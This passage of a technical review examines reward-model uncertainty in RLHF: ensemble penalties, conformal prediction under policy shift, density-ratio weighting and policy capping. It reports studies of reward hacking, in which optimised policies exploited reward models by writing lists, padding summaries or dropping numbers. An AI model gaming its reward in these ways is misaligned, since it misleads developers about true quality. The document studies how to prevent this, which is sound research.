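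The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to two responses to the blue-sky prompt. Five ensemble members score response A, a good explanation, at 2.2, 1.9, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1. Response D is polished but wrong. As in the earlier example, the members either disagree about its score (5.1, 1.2, 3.9, 0.8 and 4.0) or roughly agree (2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2).

| Response | Mean | Worst member | Variance penalty |
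|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| D, members disagree | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.57 |
| D, members agree | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The last two rules put A first when the members disagree about D. When all five overrate D, every rule puts D first.

### Where the variance penalty comes from

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a gloomier distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost for moving away from p, so the developer should count on

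effective reward = the lowest possible value of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

The adversary does best by multiplying p by e^(−r/β) and rescaling. Substituting this choice gives

effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β) under p).

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

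effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). With a very large β the adversary can hardly move, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score.

The normal formula can be very inaccurate when β is small. The next table shows the results of both versions for response D when the members disagree.

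| β | Exact formula for the five scores | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | −4.15 |

No member scored D below 0.8, so nothing in the ensemble supports a reward of −4.15. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem with a ten-member example. They still recommend the normal formula as a default, because an ensemble of 3 to 10 members gives very little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance.

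The derivation assumes that there is an adversary and that the penalty on the adversary has the same weight β as the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues make the second assumption for simplicity. They also give a Bayesian derivation without an adversary, which leads to μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertain responses. The justification for an uncertainty penalty is therefore that optimisation selects for overrated responses, since uncertainty alone doesn't justify one.

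### What a wrong recalibration factor does

With a recalibrated ensemble, σ is α times the spread, so the penalty is

α² × spread² / (2β).

The penalty is proportional to α², so any mistake in α is squared. In the earlier example of comparisons that leak information into each other, the spread was 0.2 and the correct α was 3, but the out-of-bag errors gave 1.5. With β = 0.25, the penalty is then 0.18 when it should be 0.72. Under the exact solution for KL-penalised training, the missing 0.54 makes the response about 8.7 times (e^(0.54/0.25)) as likely as it should be, relative to a response with no uncertainty. With β = 0.1, the same mistake in α makes it about 730,000 times as likely.

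Developers can avoid this sensitivity by tuning λ instead of fixing it at 1/(2β). Doubling α and dividing λ by four leaves every penalty unchanged, so a tuned λ cancels any error in α that is the same for all responses. Hahami and colleagues suspect that this happens in practice, and they warn that calibration becomes essential when developers fix λ by the formula. But tuning λ requires comparing the true quality of several optimised policies, and a developer who can measure true quality has less need of an interval. A single λ, like a single α, also can't correct a spread that is too small for some kinds of response and too large for others.

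The values of λ that work in experiments are far below those the formula gives. In their main reinforcement-learning runs, Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they set λ to 0.1 and 0.5. Miscalibration is unlikely to explain this gap, because α would have to be 0.1 or less, meaning that the ensemble members disagreed at least ten times too much. More likely, the adversary's β should be much larger than the policy's.

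### Tests with a simulated judge

Much of the evidence on penalties comes from a kind of simulation that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and optimised a policy against these models. Because the gold model can score any response, they could track "true" quality throughout.

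They found that simple curves describe the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d).

The coefficient a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly further optimisation undoes it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400) and returns to its starting value at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

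In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though they thought this result might depend on the training settings. An uncertainty penalty is instead meant to steer the policy towards responses whose scores are reliable. Gao and colleagues did not test one, and they had no intervals whose coverage they could measure.

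Coste and colleagues added ensembles to this simulation. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the main reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human judges disagree.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. The mean was the only rule that led to overoptimisation, and it did so only with flipped labels.

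These percentages exaggerate the difference between the rules. With flipped labels, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts under the mean, 58.3% under the worst-member rule and 58.2% under the variance penalty. Most of the benefit came from having five models, whichever rule combined them.

The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table shows win rates against single reward models for two other reward-model sizes, again with flipped labels.

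| Parameters per member | Best-of-n: mean | Best-of-n: variance penalty | Reinforcement learning: mean | Reinforcement learning: variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Win rates for reinforcement learning varied by 3 to 4 percentage points between the single models used as opponents, so the gaps of 7 to 8 points are suggestive but not conclusive. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation without a KL penalty, and eliminated it when a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was added. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

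The penalty also kept the policy among responses on which the members agreed, as intended. When the policy trained on the mean with flipped labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, compared with about 1.2 times under the variance penalty. The higher gold scores suggest that the members' scores for these responses were more reliable.

Ordinary validation would not have predicted which reward models were safe to optimise. Among the single models trained on correct labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

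This simulation is easier for ensembles than real training, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition and randomly flipped labels do not reproduce a bias that human judges share.

Coste and colleagues measured final quality and disagreement, not coverage.

### Different pretraining and shared failures

*Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining and one whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

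The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but differed much more on selected responses. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries for each Reddit post. This raised the average reward by 2.21 when the same model scored the summaries, by 1.96 when models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning scored them, and by 1.68 when models with different pretraining did. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one reward model and its pretraining, and an ensemble with shared pretraining would have missed more than half of that overstatement.

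Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also gave better results. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the starting policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. More cautious rules did not help with reward models of this size. In the pretraining ensemble, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and using the lowest member's score gave 88.3%. With the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean alone (73.1% against 72.1%).

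Reinforcement learning could overoptimise every kind of ensemble. The table shows the larger model's average score for policies trained as helpful assistants with the smallest reward models. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
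| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

At the lowest KL weight, different pretraining helped far more than a penalty did, and in the pretraining ensemble the penalty made the result worse. The study gives no error bars for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

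The judge in this table was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. With a separate language model as judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but there was more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

The researchers also looked for habits the policies picked up. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. After a policy was trained against a pretraining ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the researchers trained a policy to write factually consistent news summaries, it wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. The ensemble members all rewarded these habits, so the problem could not be detected from their disagreement. The researchers' explanation is that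 all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

Two differences in method may explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They used simulated labels, and they followed each policy during training, whereas *Helping or Herding?* trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL weight. Neither study measured coverage. The closest measure is the gap between 2.21 and 1.68, which shows how far a score overstates quality after selection, but quality there is judged by other reward models.

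### Reward models that report their own uncertainty

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run during training. Fu and Xue (2026) found in *UMM-RM* that four reward models took about four times as long as one to score a batch of responses. Small heads on a shared base need less compute, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) suggests that three might be enough. The paper's calibration test covers predicted preference probabilities, not reward intervals.

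Other researchers train a single model to estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, gave a reward model two outputs, a mean score and a standard deviation. They fitted both to ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from the mean score.

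The method measures uncertainty by how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions), rather than by the standard deviation itself. A response that scores far above the rest can therefore look more certain than an average one, although selection makes such scores the least reliable. For example, if two responses both have a standard deviation of 1 and one scores 3 points higher, their overlap is only 0.32. Raising the higher one's standard deviation to 3 increases the overlap to just 0.62. The effect fades once most of the policy's responses score equally high.

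The method still did well in training. With a standard reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell. With the new model, it rose for longer and reached a higher maximum than with any of the alternatives, including three rules for a five-member ensemble. Sun and colleagues also compared average uncertainty on English chat with average uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. Their model's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar material, while the ensemble's disagreement was about the same everywhere. They compared uncertainty between whole data sets and did not report how often any interval contained the true reward.

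Pan and colleagues designed their quantile-based reward model for a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm standardises their scores within the group, so that training makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. One absurdly high score can therefore make training discourage a good response. In their example, a rambling answer scores 20.0 and raises the group's average to 9.0, so training discourages a good, brief answer that scores 8.0.

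To prevent this, they multiply each standardised score by a reliability weight,

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response).

The noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval, and the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. A response with a very wide interval has little influence in either direction, whereas the variance penalty discourages uncertain responses.

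The weights depend directly on the width of the intervals, so a mistake in scale matters. Pan and colleagues convert a 90% interval into a standard deviation by dividing its full width by 1.64. But a normal 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side, so the divisor should be 3.29. Their divisor makes the noise variance four times too large. Suppose a group's scores have a variance of 4, and each has a true noise variance of 1. The signal variance is then 3, and each weight is 0.75. If the noise variance is set at 4 instead, the estimated signal variance falls to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group.

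Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but they trained no policy in their experiments and leave reinforcement learning to future work. On the half of the test examples with the lowest uncertainty, their model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in held-out ratings on three data sets, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for a deep ensemble. They give no coverage figures, even for ordinary responses, and acknowledge that a severe shift in the policy's responses may make the intervals less reliable.

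### Merged models and distance penalties

Fu and Xue try to get the benefits of an ensemble from one ordinary reward model. They start with a mixture of experts, a network in which several alternative versions of a layer process different inputs. Each of these layers has one shared expert that is always active and seven others, of which the network uses two, four or six at a time. After training the network on preferences, they average the experts' weights, with the shared expert counting for 75%. The merged model runs as fast as a single reward model but takes about twice as long to train. It also has no separate members whose predictions can be compared to estimate uncertainty.

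A language model compared responses from policies of 1.1 billion parameters, some trained against the merged models and others against four-member ensembles. The table gives the merged model's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Ensemble rule | Merged, 4 experts active: won / lost | Merged, 6 experts active: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8% / 17.1% | 22.0% / 17.6% |
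| Worst member | 27.0% / 9.6% | 28.3% / 11.5% |
| Variance penalty | 16.5% / 9.6% | 23.9% / 13.7% |

The plain mean performed best of the three ensemble rules here, unlike in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests. The merged models' gold score still fell after its peak, but it stayed well above a single reward model's. Fu and Xue measured only quality, and a merged model produces no intervals to check.

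A penalty can also depend on how unusual a response is, whether or not an ensemble disagrees about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives one from the reward model's internal features. If h is a response's feature vector, measured from a reference point, and Σ is the covariance of the features among the starting policy's responses, the penalty grows with

√(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

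A feature that rarely varies in the starting policy's responses has a small variance in Σ, so even a modest change in it incurs a large penalty. That could catch the sudden rise in lists that all members of an ensemble rewarded, but it would penalise a new and better style just as much. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n. It proves that caution about unfamiliar responses can improve selection in a simplified setting, which it describes as an unrealistic model of language and rewards.

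*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to give lower scores where a policy might exploit it. Policies trained on this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, while an ordinary reward model without the penalty led to overoptimisation. The comparison uses win rates, which measure quality but not coverage.

The largest reported reduction is in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), which combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement between annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, so the figure may not carry over to language models.

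### Comparing the rules on mathematics problems

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. Besides the three rules above, the researchers tested the best single reward model, weights that account for how the models' errors are related, and CARE, a published method that tries to remove influences the reward models share. The counts are calculated from the reported shares.

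| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Worst member | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weights | 13 |

No rule differed reliably from the mean. The penalty beat the mean by one problem in 120, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The test was also hard for every rule, because the language model answered correctly only about 3% of the time and 76 of the 120 problems had no correct answer to select.

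The evidence for using an ensemble at all was stronger. Averaging the scores of five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and the winning score overstated quality by less. Of the alternatives to the mean, only the covariance weights did not make this overstatement worse.

The comparison covers one task, one weak language model and at most 32 candidates, with no policy training. No selected answer exceeded its guaranteed limit on overstatement, but every limit was at the maximum the scale allowed because there was too little data. Afrin and Shihab state that this result does not measure coverage.

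### Better policies do not prove better intervals

A penalty can improve the policy even if the ensemble's intervals are wrong. Suppose response D has a mean score of 3.0 and a spread of 1.5, but its true quality on the same scale is −0.5. The supposed 95% interval, about 0.1 to 5.9, misses the true value. Yet a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers D's score to 1.9, just below A's 1.99, so the developer still chooses the right response.

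Intervals with perfect coverage can also fail to reduce overoptimisation. If every response has an interval of the same width, subtracting the same penalty from every score does not change their ranking. A useful penalty requires wider intervals for the responses that the reward model overrates, while correct coverage requires intervals wide enough for the errors that actually occur. Measuring final quality mainly tests whether the overrated responses have wider intervals, especially when the researchers have tuned λ.

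No published study seems to recalibrate a reward-model ensemble with out-of-bag errors, as Folie and Hutchinson do for alloys, and then optimise a policy against it, though one may exist under another name. Simulated judges make the experiment feasible. A researcher could repeat Coste and colleagues' set-up, train the ensemble members on resampled prompts, and use the gold model's score gaps to compute α. Because the gold model's labels record only which response is better, the researcher would first need to rescale the members' scores to the gold model's units.

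Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with both the gold model and the ensemble. The same kind of data would show coverage at every n up to 12,500 without new human judgements. It would also show whether a penalty worked because the intervals stayed accurate under selection, or because they became inaccurate but still ranked the responses well enough.

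## Can the intervals be recalibrated for the optimised policy?

A recalibration factor α computed on the starting policy's responses is fitted to text that the optimised policy may rarely write. A developer can update α by giving more weight to the old labelled responses that the optimised policy is more likely to write, or by paying people to judge new responses from that policy. Reweighting needs no new labels, but the old labels lose most of their value for estimating α after fairly mild optimisation.

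### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out examples to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. In its simplest form, the developer fits a model, computes its absolute errors on m labelled examples that were not used in training, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate δ, each interval extends above and below the prediction by the error in position (m + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 held-out examples and δ = 10%, this is the 18th smallest error. The error on a new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the interval contains the true value 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but a poor model's intervals are wide.

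The coverage guarantee fails when the source of the responses changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why using two kinds of input, one easier to predict than the other. Suppose 90% of the labelled responses are plain prose, with errors below 1, and 10% are lists, with errors spread evenly between 1 and 3. The 90% cut-off is then 1. If the optimised policy writes lists half the time, intervals of ±1 cover only half of its responses.

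*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each held-out error by a density ratio, the probability of that response under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Lists get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and prose gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The weighted cut-off rises to 2.6, which covers all the prose and 80% of the lists, or 90% overall. If the shift instead makes easy inputs more common, the cut-off shrinks, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes.

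The calculation also includes the new response's own density ratio. The new response's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the ratio is large enough compared with the total weight of the labelled responses, the cut-off is infinite and the method gives no usable interval.

Weighting assumes that people would judge any given response the same way as before, and that only the mix of responses has changed. It also requires the right ratios, which are hard to estimate in many fields. For language models, a developer who has both policies can compute the ratio for any response by multiplying the probabilities each policy gives to its successive words, then dividing one product by the other.

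### Inputs chosen with the fitted model

These weights are not quite right when the labelled examples also helped train the model that chose the new inputs. Fannjiang and colleagues call this problem feedback covariate shift, and they correct for it by giving each training example a density ratio from a different policy.

Conformal prediction treats each of the n + 1 examples, old and new, as if it might have been the new one. If training example 7 had been the new one, the model would have been trained on the other examples, including the one that is actually new, and optimising against that model would have produced a slightly different policy. The weight for example 7 must come from that policy. Since the new example's value is unknown, the calculation is repeated for many candidate values, and the interval consists of those whose weighted rank is not too extreme.

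With 96 training examples and 111 candidate values, this would require fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, a shortcut reduces the number to 97. For a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, even the shortcut would require training 10,001 reward models and optimising a separate policy for each.

Data splitting avoids this. The developer trains the reward model on one set of labels and keeps another for calibration. The calibration labels do not influence the policy, so one density ratio function works for all of them and the ordinary weighted method is valid.

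Out-of-bag examples do not count as a separate set, because the policy trains against the whole ensemble, and most of its members were trained on each example. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of weight should be nearly the same if no single example has much effect on the policy. Even then, the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

### Experiments on designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on proteins, where they could look up the true value of every design. Their first experiment used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of these differences. Fannjiang and colleagues trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 of the combinations, then sampled a new protein with probability proportional to e^(prediction/β). The exact solution for KL-penalised training has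 the same formula when every combination is equally likely at the start. They set the strength of optimisation, 1/β, to 0, 2, 4 or 6.

In 2,000 trials of each setting, the intervals for blue fluorescence met their 90% target. The highest coverage was 92.4%, with 96 training examples and the strongest optimisation. Intervals became narrower with more training data and wider with stronger optimisation. With 96 examples at a strength of 4, and with 96 or 192 at a strength of 6, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the data, so they were correct but gave the engineer no information.

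Using a single density ratio function for all the training examples, as for ordinary covariate shift, often made the intervals wider than necessary. The excess width grew with stronger optimisation and with less data. The simpler weights were therefore conservative in these experiments, but no theorem guarantees that they will be.

The second experiment used data splitting, with about 7.5 million variants of a viral shell protein for training a neural network and 10,000 others for calibration. The network predicted how well each variant packages genetic material. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every strength from 1 to 7. Up to a strength of 4, almost all the intervals were finite and their average width hardly grew. At a strength of 7, more than 17% of the designed proteins had infinite intervals.

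### Computing α with weights

The same idea can be applied to Folie and Hutchinson's procedure. They choose α from the value that a share p of the standardised residuals do not exceed. The weighted version instead uses the value at or below which the residuals hold a share p of the total weight.

If the ten residuals from the earlier alloy example (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6 and 6.0) came from held-out responses, equal weights and p = 0.683 would give an α of 1.5. Suppose instead that under the optimised policy the responses with residuals 1.9 and 2.6 have density ratios of 2 and 4, and the other eight have ratios of 0.5. The total weight is then 10. Residuals up to 1.9 account for 55% of it and residuals up to 2.6 for 95%, so α rises to 2.6.

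That calculation leaves out the new response's own ratio. If that ratio is 4, the total becomes 14 and the residuals up to 2.6 hold just under 68% of it, so α rises to 6.0. If it is 5, all ten residuals hold only 67% of the total, so the interval is infinite.

At the confidence level p used to choose α, the resulting interval is exactly a weighted conformal interval, so it has the same coverage guarantee. At any other level it depends on the normal distribution, as before.

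Optimised responses tend to score too high, and α changes only the width of an interval, so a symmetric interval is wider than necessary on the upper side. A developer who mainly wants to know how bad a response might be could instead weight signed residuals, with overestimates positive, and compute only a lower limit for quality. The conformal guarantee also holds for that limit.

### What weighting does to the number of labels

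When a few responses carry most of the weight, the others contribute little. The usual measure of the loss is the effective number of labels,

(sum of the ratios)² / (sum of the squared ratios),

which is 100 / 22 = 4.5 for the ten residuals above. With many labels it approaches m / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one and 1 + χ² is the average squared ratio.

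Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved that the error in the weighted intervals' coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m if this divergence, χ², is finite, and more slowly if it is infinite. A companion paper, Pournaderi's *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), shows that part of this error is unavoidable. For any rule that sets a cut-off from the same labels, some distribution of errors makes the coverage vary by an amount proportional to √((1 + χ²) / m).

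Best-of-n sampling multiplies a response's probability density by n × u^(n − 1), where u is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below it. The average square of this density ratio under the starting policy is n² / (2n − 1), which matches a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). So m labelled responses from the starting policy, weighted by this ratio, have an effective sample size of about m × (2n − 1) / n².

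| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Worth of 1,000 labels | Upper limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 438 | 529 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 121 | 160 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 31 | 42 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2 | 3 |

With 1,000 labels, about 57% of the winners of best-of-256 would get an infinite 90% interval.

The last column gives a limit that applies to any policy. The KL divergence D is the new policy's average log ratio, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Therefore 1 + χ² is at least e^D, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, and m labels are worth at most m × e^(−D). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, similarly found that estimating averages by reweighting takes a sample of about e^D.

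At 10 nats, e^D is about 22,000, so 1,000 labels are worth less than a twentieth of one label. The true value can be far below this upper limit. If the starting policy's scores are normally distributed, the exact solution for KL-penalised training has 1 + χ² = e^(2D), and 1,000 labels are worth 135 at 1 nat, 18 at 2 nats and fewer than 3 at 3 nats.

Reward gaps require more labels if both responses come from the optimised policy, because their importance ratios multiply. If both are independent winners of best-of-16, a thousand labelled pairs have an effective sample size of 15, compared with 121 if only one is a winner. A developer can avoid this by measuring every gap against a reference response from the starting policy.

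A high ratio does little harm if it affects few of the new policy's responses. Pournaderi's example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new. Its members have a ratio of about 21, but χ² is only 0.2, so 1,000 labels are still worth about 830 on average. But coverage within the subgroup would remain very uncertain.

The developer could also weight by a few features of a response, such as its score and length, instead of its full text. A policy may be 20 nats from its starting point when measured on full text but only 2 nats away on these features, and then many more labels would keep a useful weight. But this works only if responses with the same features have the same distribution of errors under both policies. If the policy has learned to use neat headings and the features don't include headings, the weights will be wrong.

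### A test with a fixed prediction model

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured both the benefit and the drawback of weighting. They used a fixed world model, which predicts what a robot's camera will see after an action. They drew calibration and test sets from 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The calibration sets favoured small movements, and the test sets favoured large ones, where the model's errors were larger. They estimated the density ratios with a classifier that distinguished the two sets without using any outcomes. The KL divergences below are calculated from their formula for the shift.

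| KL divergence (nats) | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, weighted | Coverage, weights capped at 5 | Effective number, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.16 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.63 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.31 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Weighting fully restored coverage, and the intervals were only about 8% wider at the strongest shift than with no shift. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%, because the capped weights no longer match the movements the robot will make.

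Even the strongest shift was smaller than the one best-of-16 causes. The researchers also chose that shift in advance, with no optimiser searching for the model's mistakes. Stronger optimisation would leave too few effective labels for a good result.

### Limiting the policy to what the labels support

If old labels cannot support intervals for a distant policy, a developer can restrict how far the policy moves. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy whose average harm is within the user's tolerance, and an optimised policy that may not be safe. They cap the density ratio between the two at a number c, so that the deployed policy's probabilities are proportional to

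min(optimised probability, c × safe probability).

The method chooses the cap c by starting with a value so low that the deployed policy is almost identical to the safe one, then raising it in steps. At each step, it estimates the average harm by weighting labelled responses from earlier policies, starting with the safe one, and adds a margin that assumes the worst outcome for the next response. It keeps the last cap before the estimate first exceeds the tolerance. The cap is enforced during use by rejecting some of the policy's proposed responses, so the policy doesn't need retraining.

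In the example of the four explanations of the blue sky, strong optimisation raised the polished wrong answer D from 0.5% to 57%, a ratio of 113, and the good answer A from 20% to 41%, a ratio of 2.1. With c = 3, D falls to 3% and A rises to 92%, and average quality is 8.7 rather than the 5.5 reached without the cap. A thousand labels from the starting policy are worth about 220 for the capped policy and 15 for the uncapped one. The cap works well here because the good answer was already common. If the starting policy had produced A as rarely as D, the cap would have limited both equally.

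Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm stays within the tolerance plus an instability term, which is larger if replacing one labelled example would change the chosen cap a lot. They tested the method on three tabular data sets and on a small language model that designs sequences. Without control, over 80% of the model's sequences eventually broke the design rules. The method kept violations near the chosen level, and moderate limits gave slightly better designs, probably because fewer attempts were wasted. A separate test on medical answers filtered out doubtful claims and did not limit a policy.

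The method could be adapted to reward models by counting a response as harmful if the ensemble's interval does not contain the response's measured quality. The developer would then learn how far the policy can move before the existing intervals stop working. The guarantee would still hold only on average over prompts, and the method's practical version relies on approximate weights.

Prinster and colleagues also explain why the developer should not compute intervals for many policies and deploy the one that looks best. Each interval's guarantee applies to a policy fixed in advance. Choosing a policy by its intervals favours those whose labels happened to look good, so the guarantee no longer holds. If each of 20 policies independently has a 10% chance of looking safer than it is, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. The earlier protein paper recommended using the intervals to choose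 the strength of optimisation. The intervals can still help find promising settings, but the chosen policy then needs to be checked on new data.

### Reweighting the reward model itself

Density ratios can also correct the reward model's scores. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model after each stage of training without collecting new labels. They reuse the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. They also penalise divergence from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one.

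On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for standard training. A larger reward model judged the summaries. When a different language model provided both the labels and the final judgements, the rates were 70.4% and 57.0%.

The weights probably explain little of this gain. Raw ratios vary too much to use, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into a weight of 1.014. Refitting therefore gives nearly all pairs about the same weight. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The method may be a good way to train a policy, but these results provide little evidence about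 whether weighting can correct a large shift, and the method produces no intervals.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit on how far an uncorrected reward model can mislead. The error in the policy's average reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution).

They also show how to split the first factor into one part for a change in prompts and another for a change in the policy. For best-of-16 with unchanged prompts, the factor is 2.9. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and errors, the root-mean-square error was 1, so the limit is 2.9, and the winner's score overstated its quality by 1.25. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 22 and the overstatement was 2.3. At 10 nats the factor is at least 148, so the limit is too loose to be useful. Calculating the limit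 also requires the reward model's true error on ordinary responses, which comparisons do not directly measure.

### Labelling what the policy writes now

Fresh labels from the current policy all have a weight of 1, so each one counts fully. For best-of-256, eight fresh labels are as useful as 1,000 old ones. With fresh labels, ordinary conformal prediction applies again without a density ratio.

With m fresh labels, the chance that the miss rate exceeds its target by more than γ is at most e^(−2mγ²), a standard result that Pournaderi also uses. With 600 labels, an interval meant to have 90% coverage has a miss rate above 15% in at most one calibration out of 20.

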